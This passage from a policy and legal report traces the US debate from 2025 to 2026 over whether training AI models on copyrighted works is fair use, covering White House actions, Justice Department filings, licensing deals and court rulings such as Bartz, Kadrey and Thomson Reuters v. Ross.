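The Authors Alliance, which had also told OSTP that training is fair use, asked for more government action than OpenAI did. It expected developers to win in court but worried about how long that would take, because the lawsuits over Google's book scanning and its use of Oracle's code had each lasted more than ten years. Large companies can withstand a long wait better than startups and university researchers can. The group therefore suggested that the administration support fair use in the current cases, and that Congress name AI training in the statute as an example of fair use.

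The Authors Alliance also wanted Congress to stop contracts from overriding fair use. When a university library licenses a database on terms that forbid text mining, its researchers cannot mine the articles even if copyright law would let them. The group cited the EU, which makes such terms unenforceable. The EU rule protects mining by research organizations, but the group wanted American law to limit these contracts "broadly".

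Many of the group's members are academics who do text mining themselves. They probably depend less on royalties than novelists or songwriters do, which may explain why a group of authors opposed licensing. But it wrote that AI tools that reproduce entire works verbatim "may be a step too far".

### What the Action Plan left out

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. It does not contain the word "copyright". The phrase "intellectual property" appears once, in a sentence about protecting American AI companies' talent, intellectual property and systems from security risks, including theft. The table compares the plan with what each side had requested.

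| Request | Who made it | The plan |
|---|---|---|
| Support fair use for training | OpenAI, AI Progress, Andreessen Horowitz, Authors Alliance | Nothing |
| Release more government data | OpenAI, Foundation for American Innovation, Authors Alliance | Yes, mainly scientific data |
| Influence copyright rules abroad | OpenAI, for looser rules; Copyright Alliance and Motion Picture Association, for stricter ones | Nothing |
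| Create no new exception or opt-out | All the copyright groups | Proposed none |
| Encourage licensing | All the copyright groups | Nothing |
| Bring in disclosure rules | Copyright Alliance, Digital Media Licensing Association, Association of American Publishers | Nothing |
| Act against pirate sites | Association of American Publishers | Nothing |

The Action Plan's omission of fair use suited the copyright groups better than the AI developers, because the groups had mainly asked the government to do nothing. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called the omission a "surprising snub" to the AI industry, and the Recording Academy, which represents musicians, called it "a small yet meaningful victory". The victory was small because the developers believed existing law already favored them.

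Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, explained the omission at a public event the following week. He said the executive branch could do little about fair use because interpreting it was a matter for the courts or possibly Congress. Sag had told OSTP much the same in March. Kratsios's remarks appear in the Copyright Alliance's *Top Ten Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2025*. His explanation is sound with respect to changing the law, but it doesn't cover everything the two sides had asked for, because the executive branch also negotiates with foreign governments about copyright and can take a side in a lawsuit.

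### "Not doable"

At a summit in Washington to launch the plan, Trump said nobody could run a successful AI program if they had to pay for every article or book the system had read. "You just can't do it because it's not doable", he said, according to the transcript in the Institute for Policy Innovation's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*. Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) quoted him at greater length. Trump compared training to a person gaining knowledge from a book without breaking the law, and said of paying every content provider, "China's not doing it". He also set a limit, saying, "You can't copy or plagiarize an article."

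His distinction between learning from an article and copying it resembles the one AI companies draw between training and output. It does not account for the fact that training involves making copies, while reading a book does not. His claim about payment also addresses a more extreme position than the copyright groups held. They wanted developers to license the works they chose to use and leave out the rest.

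The speech had no legal effect, because only Congress can amend the Copyright Act and judges decide what fair use means. Trump signed three executive orders at the summit, on AI infrastructure, technology exports and political bias in the AI that the government buys, but none dealt with copyright. Chatterjee (2025) writes in *Trump derides copyright and state rules in AI Action Plan launch* that the president "seemed to riff" and that administration officials told reporters the courts should settle the issue. The Publishers Weekly headline fits the speech better than it fits the plan, which did not change copyright law.

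The AAP had praised the plan before Trump spoke. Its president, Maria Pallante, thanked the administration for its leadership and for consulting interested groups, and the association noted that the plan did not include the cuts to copyright protection that some technology companies had wanted. Pallante had been hopeful since at least March, when she told the London Book Fair that the first Trump administration was "generally pretty good on IP" but named the technology industry's presence in Washington as the "X factor", Publishers Weekly reported. Complete Music Update (2025), a music trade publication, concluded that the plan gave no guidance either way and that the president's remarks "very much favour AI companies". The Copyright Alliance's monthly news roundup reported the omission and Kratsios's explanation without praise or complaint and did not mention the speech.

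### A second request for comments

The plan called for OSTP to ask the public which federal rules hinder AI, and OSTP did so on September 26, 2025. The Copyright Alliance (2025) replied on October 27 that copyright was not one of them. It argued that the real barriers to AI innovation were copyright exceptions and opt-outs, because they would undermine licensing and, in time, the supply of new human work to train on. Developers would then have to train on AI output, and their models would get worse, which researchers call model collapse. The Alliance cited a 2024 paper in *Nature* which found that this happens when models learn indiscriminately from material other models produced. But developers can choose what they train on, and existing books and films would not disappear, so the paper supports a much weaker warning than the Alliance's.

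The Alliance also described copyrighted works as "a national strategic asset", a phrase the Action Plan applies to high-quality data at the start of a passage on scientific datasets. It again asked for a disclosure requirement, although OSTP was looking for rules to remove.

The News/Media Alliance (2025) likewise denied that intellectual property was an obstacle to AI. Whitford (2025) reported in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use* that groups on both sides mostly agreed to leave fair use to the courts. There was at least one exception, an organization backed by large technology companies that urged the Justice Department to intervene in the lawsuits, as Schliep (2025) reported in *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases*.

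### What the White House told Congress

Senators had already proposed several bills in the week or so around the plan's release:

- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works without express consent.
- Peter Welch and three colleagues introduced the TRAIN Act, which would give copyright owners a subpoena process for finding out whether a developer had trained on their works.
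- Four senators released a draft of the Block BEARD Act, under which courts could block foreign pirate sites. The Copyright Alliance supported it.

The TRAIN Act would require narrower disclosure than the public records the Alliance wanted, because a developer would have to respond only when a copyright owner asked.

On March 20, 2026, the White House (2026) sent Congress its own recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. This time the administration stated its view that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but it acknowledged that others disagree and supported letting the courts decide. It asked Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision. That advice counted against both Hawley's bill and the fair use statute that the Authors Alliance wanted.

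The White House also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. The Copyright Alliance had written in October that collective licensing would work better without the fear of antitrust trouble, while the Motion Picture Association had seen no need for such a change. But the White House added that the law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required", so a developer could still decline to pay. It did not propose requiring disclosure of training data, and it wanted to bar states from regulating AI development, which could block state disclosure laws.

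The Copyright Alliance (2026) welcomed the framework the same day. Kupferschmid said the White House had recognized "differing views" on fair use and agreed with the Alliance that judges should decide. He didn't mention that the White House had also stated its own view. In the same statement, he applauded Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, especially its provisions on the use of copyrighted works for training. The law firm Alston & Bird listed copyright as one of the areas where Blackburn's draft differs from the framework. The Alliance was evidently willing to let Congress act on training if the bill was favorable.

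### The Justice Department takes a side

On September 1, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed a statement of interest in the New York litigation against OpenAI, a step Andreessen Horowitz had asked the administration to take eighteen months earlier. The department filed under a statute that lets it speak for the United States in any pending case without the court's permission. It cited the three goals of Trump's 2025 order, which the Copyright Alliance had said copyright advances.

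The department called training highly transformative and asked the judge to consider it separately from a model's output. On this view, if a chatbot reproduces an article, the remedy should address that output, not the training. The department also rejected market dilution, the theory that training harms a work's market because the model's output floods it with competing works. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026) notes that the filing does not bind the court, and that claims over pirated sources or memorized text may survive even if the judge accepts the department's argument. The department argued from existing law and left room for Congress to legislate later.

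This was formally consistent with leaving the question to the courts, since the judge still decides. But it was far from the "no touch" policy the Copyright Alliance had requested, and it disproved Kratsios's suggestion that the executive branch could do little.

The department also argued that a licensing requirement would harm competition. Only the largest technology companies could afford licenses, it said, so the requirement would give them an oligopoly and work as "large subsidies for old mainstream media", quoted by Albanese (2026) in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. The News/Media Alliance had told OSTP the opposite in March 2025. It wrote that smaller AI companies were often the ones exploring deals with publishers, for instance by sharing revenue, while dominant firms tied their AI products to search so that publishers could not refuse the AI products without losing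 readers from search. Revenue sharing lowers the cost of entry because a startup pays only as it earns, but the News/Media Alliance did not show that anyone could train a leading model that way. The department, in a footnote, took "no position" on whether a licensing system would be financially feasible, although its warning about an oligopoly depends on what licenses would cost.

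## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

The copyright groups and the AI developers disagree on whether America needs unlicensed training to stay ahead of China, whether licensing could supply the data instead, and whether courts can settle the law without Congress. By late 2026 there was evidence on all three questions, though much of it was indirect.

### China

OpenAI's national-security argument of March 2025 has three premises:

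1. Chinese developers can train on any data they like.
2. American developers could not get enough data without fair use.
3. Access to data decides the race.

The claim about Chinese developers misstates the law, though it is close to right about practice. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to take training data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property. The Measures exempt developers who offer no service to the Chinese public, as the Foundation for American Innovation told the White House. But those developers are still subject to China's Copyright Law, which does not list commercial text and data mining among its permitted uses.

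Enforcement has been light. In 2024, internet courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou each held an AI platform liable for images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. They awarded 10,000 and 30,000 yuan (about $1,400 and $4,200), amounts unlikely to deter anyone. Both cases concerned output. The Guangzhou court refused to order Ultraman's removal from the training data because the defendant had not trained the model. The Hangzhou court indicated that copying for training could be lawful if the developer was not trying to reproduce the original expression.

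Some Chinese developers have been open about using pirated books. *DeepSeek-VL* (Lu et al., 2024) reports that DeepSeek's data included about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and Meta had also used pirate libraries, so in practice developers in both countries had much the same access. The gap OpenAI feared would open only if American courts ruled against the American developers.

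It is unclear how much American developers could do without fair use. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. So a developer can build a useful model without relying on fair use, but nobody has shown that this works for the most advanced models. Companies could add licensed works, or train in Japan or Singapore, as Sag had pointed out. America would lose some of its industry if companies moved abroad, but that would not make China the winner of the AI race.

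The claim that data decides the race is the weakest of the three. OpenAI did not think DeepSeek's R1 had overtaken the best American models, although it believed Chinese developers already had all the data they wanted. Computing power probably matters more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Nobody has documented a fourteenfold gap in data, although Epoch AI's estimate compares only two sites and doesn't measure the gap between the countries.

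OpenAI could answer that computing power is of little use without data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Because the computation needed is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, the ideal amount of data grows with the square root of the computing budget. A developer with fourteen times its rival's computing power would want nearly four times as much text. By this rule, a data shortage would hurt the better-equipped American companies more. But the rule covers only the initial training on text. Developers now also spend heavily on later stages, in which models practice on problems with checkable answers, and those stages need few copyrighted books.

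Even the administration made a weaker claim than OpenAI did. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) warned that a licensing requirement would put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage" against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. The department declined to say whether the requirement would be an existential threat to the industry. Its claim leaves more room to weigh authors' interests than OpenAI's warning of a lost race did.

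The Copyright Alliance replies that strong copyright is America's advantage over China, and history offers some support for this. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) compares Italian states that gained copyright law through Napoleon's conquests with states that did not. Basic copyright increased the number and quality of new operas, but later extensions to very long terms brought no clear benefit. The study therefore supports having copyright, but it offers little evidence on whether a new right over AI training would produce more films or novels. Strict copyright also cannot explain America's lead in AI, because American developers built their models largely on works they had not licensed.

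### Licensing

The Copyright Alliance's best evidence that licensing works is that companies keep buying licenses. In its October 2026 amicus brief in the OpenAI litigation, the Alliance cited Amazon's agreement with the *New York Times*, Universal Music's agreements with Stability AI and Nvidia, and the major record labels' deals with the music company Klay. It also cited Princeton University Press, which partnered with the licensing firm Cashmere that August. Most parties keep their prices secret, so there is no reliable total for the market. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon would pay the *Times* $20 million to $25 million a year.

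Books cost more per item than news articles. The *Times* has an archive of millions of articles, so Amazon's payment comes to a few dollars per article. According to the Authors Guild, HarperCollins offered authors a deal in 2024 in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year license, split equally between author and publisher. At that rate, a million books would cost $5 billion. The richest developers could afford that, but a startup could not, which lends some support to the Justice Department's warning about an oligopoly.

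For large catalogs, then, price is not the main obstacle. Licensing is harder for works without an organized owner, such as blogs, forum posts, amateur photographs and out-of-print books. The deals leave out the people who made these works because no developer will negotiate with them one at a time. Sag (2026) called content licensing at internet scale "impossible" in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation argued in another brief that training licenses are workable. Cate Blanchett, who had signed the 2025 letter to the White House, joined them. Both claims can be true, since licensing is workable for publishers, studios and record labels but not for the open web.

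Many of the deals are also poor evidence of what developers would pay for training alone. The Getty Images deal that the Alliance cites lets the search company Perplexity display Getty's pictures. The Justice Department noted that publishers can sell access to real-time or paywalled material whether or not training is fair use. Other licenses are part of lawsuit settlements, such as Universal's with the song generator Udio in October 2025. Sag argued that neither kind of deal establishes a broader market.

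The Alliance warned in 2025 that developers would stop signing licenses if they expected not to need them. Two federal judges ruled largely in developers' favor that June, but developers evidently kept signing, since most of the deals named in the Alliance's brief came afterward. Neither ruling settled the question for the whole industry, though, and developers still had reason to fear losing the next case.

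These deals matter in court because copyright owners count the license fees they did not receive as market harm. Developers call this circular, since the court has yet to decide whether they had to pay. Without some limit, an owner could defeat any fair use claim by offering to sell a license for the use.

The Alliance answered by citing *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 case about an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The federal appeals court that covers New York counted the publishers' lost license fees as harm, but limited such harm to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying licenses met this test because a clearinghouse was already selling them. The limit makes the reasoning less circular, and it explains why the Alliance emphasizes each new licensing deal.

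Sag replies that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. The same appeals court took that view in 2006, when it allowed a publisher to print small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band. The number of licensing deals therefore can't settle the argument by itself, because the lost fees count for little if training is transformative and for a lot if it is more like Texaco's photocopying.

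### Bartz, Kadrey and the Copyright Office

The Alliance argued for leaving fair use to judges because the answer depends on facts that vary from one lawsuit to the next. It counted "nearly forty" suits in March 2025, and by June 2026 there were more than 100, according to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026). The early rulings support the view that these facts are important, but they also show how slowly case-by-case decisions produce a rule.

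In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled separately on the different ways Anthropic had used books. He held that training its Claude models on them was fair use, calling it transformative, "spectacularly so". Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and thrown away the paper. Alsup held that this was fair use too, because each digital copy replaced a printed one the company owned. But he rejected fair use for the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library, and let that claim proceed to trial.

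The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, but they did complain that it would lead to a flood of competing works. Alsup compared this to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will one day write competing books. He also held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market in licenses for training.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but with great reluctance. He agreed that training was highly transformative and rejected the claim for lost license fees as circular. Meta's models could not be made to reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. But Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time.

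Chhabria expected copyright owners to win many cases with this argument, known as market dilution. The thirteen authors lost because they barely argued it and had no meaningful evidence for it. He stressed that his ruling covered only them and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

Bruni (2026), in *Training on Trial*, notes that the judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup required Anthropic to justify its pirated library as a separate use. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they served, which made the downloads easier to excuse. A developer that had trained on pirated books therefore faced very different risks depending on the judge.

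In September 2025, before trial, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement shows how much piracy can cost, but it is weak evidence of what training is worth because Alsup had already held the training lawful. It also left out many authors, since a book qualified only if it had an identifying number and timely registration with the Copyright Office. Those conditions, together with the removal of duplicates, cut more than seven million files to fewer than half a million works.

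The U.S. Copyright Office had already taken a position between the two sides in its May 2025 report. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Its range ran from noncommercial research whose outputs do not reproduce the works, at the fair-use end, to copying from pirate sources to generate competing material when licenses are reasonably available. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of market harm, though it acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", and it also counted lost license fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Like the Alliance, it wanted licensing to grow without government intervention for now.

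The report doesn't bind judges, and its political standing was weak from the start because President Trump dismissed the head of the office the day after it appeared. The Justice Department rejected dilution in 2026 partly because it wanted courts to judge output separately from training. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), from the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the department also argued that a new work in the same genre does no harm that copyright recognizes if it isn't substantially similar to the original.

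The argument about genre is strong, since copyright has never protected novelists from competition with other people's novels. Separating output from training is harder to accept, because the statute requires courts to consider the effect of the use on the market, and developers train models to produce output.

### The Ross Intelligence appeal

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled for the copyright owner. The dispute in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) began well before ChatGPT.

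Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions, and needed examples to train it. It hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge found that the questions resembled 2,243 of the headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

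The appeals court held that the headnotes had enough of a "creative spark" for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the material for a purpose highly similar to its owner's and meant to compete directly with that owner. It had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

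Unlike generative AI, Ross's tool only returned existing passages, drawn from about ten million court opinions that nobody owns. That difference helps both sides. Ross lost even though its users never saw a headnote, which weakens developers' argument that training is harmless if the output contains no copied text. But Ross copied one company's product to build a rival to it, while a chatbot is trained on millions of sources and serves thousands of purposes, most of which don't compete with any particular book. News publishers have the closest parallel with Thomson Reuters, because people can ask a chatbot for the news instead of reading a newspaper.

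The Copyright Alliance stated its view in the title of a post, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection is reasonable for headnotes, since editors generally follow the language of the opinions they summarize, but it would seldom help a company that had copied novels.

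The case also shows the risk of waiting for the courts. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Ross closed its service in 2021, blaming the expense of the lawsuit. Ross lost the appeal five years later, and that ruling settled only part of the case. The Authors Alliance had warned the White House that startups could not survive such delays. The Copyright Alliance offered no answer to that in its 2025 filing, though authors without much money face the same problem.

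### The OpenAI litigation

The Third Circuit's ruling does not bind the federal court in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the largest group of cases. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen such cases were brought together before Stein in April 2025. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on fair use and related claims.

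Stein has already dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI illegally bypassed a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that Stein dismissed it because robots.txt instructions are "merely requests". The Alliance had made much the same point in its objection to opt-outs, when it called the file inadequate. Under this ruling, a songwriter who relies on robots.txt has no remedy under the law against bypassing technical protections when a crawler ignores the file.

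On November 6 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, of which 29 supported the copyright owners, 19 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 supported neither. These numbers reflect how well each side organized more than the strength of its legal arguments. Sag's brief formally supports neither party, but OpenAI included it among the 20 filings backing fair use from which it published excerpts.

In its own brief, the Copyright Alliance accused the defendants of looking for "categorical holdings where there are none" in older fair use cases, though it headed this part of the brief "AI Training Does Not Serve a Transformative Purpose", which is close to a categorical rule. It argued that the older cases, on book search, image search and software, involved different uses, and that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were poor guides. It relied heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, in which the Supreme Court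 held in 2023 that licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine served the same purpose as the photograph he had worked from, so the portrait's new style did not make the use fair. The Alliance inferred that a model trained on articles to produce articles also shares the original's purpose.

The Alliance had quoted CCIA, a technology trade group, in 2025 in support of leaving the law alone, but CCIA filed on the other side. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA concedes that OpenAI used the works without permission. It argues that developers copy books and articles to extract statistical patterns, not for anyone to read, and that copyright exists to promote progress rather than shield established owners from competition. This argument describes the training stage well but is less convincing for a finished chatbot that can summarize current news.

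The Authors Alliance focused on dilution, which it called "ordinary competition". It argued that the fourth fair use factor covers uses that substitute for an author's protected expression, not new works that compete for the same readers. It also warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If a court can count harm from works that copy nothing, a future plaintiff could use the same rule against human writers who learned a genre by reading it.

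On the other side, the Association of American Publishers warned of lost revenue from a flood of AI-generated books. Unions of actors and writers quoted an early OpenAI employee who had predicted that genre novelists would worry about "us substituting for them on Amazon". The prediction is useful evidence that OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it doesn't measure lost sales. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they lacked evidence of that kind.

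The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither party, suggested judging the training of ChatGPT's models separately from the chatbot's answers. It thought the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, Rijo reports. Such a ruling would protect the developers' past training while letting news publishers sell licenses for the use of their pages in answers.

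Stein had not ruled by late November 2026. He can decide for either side, or find that disputed facts, such as how many sales the publishers have lost to ChatGPT, need a trial.
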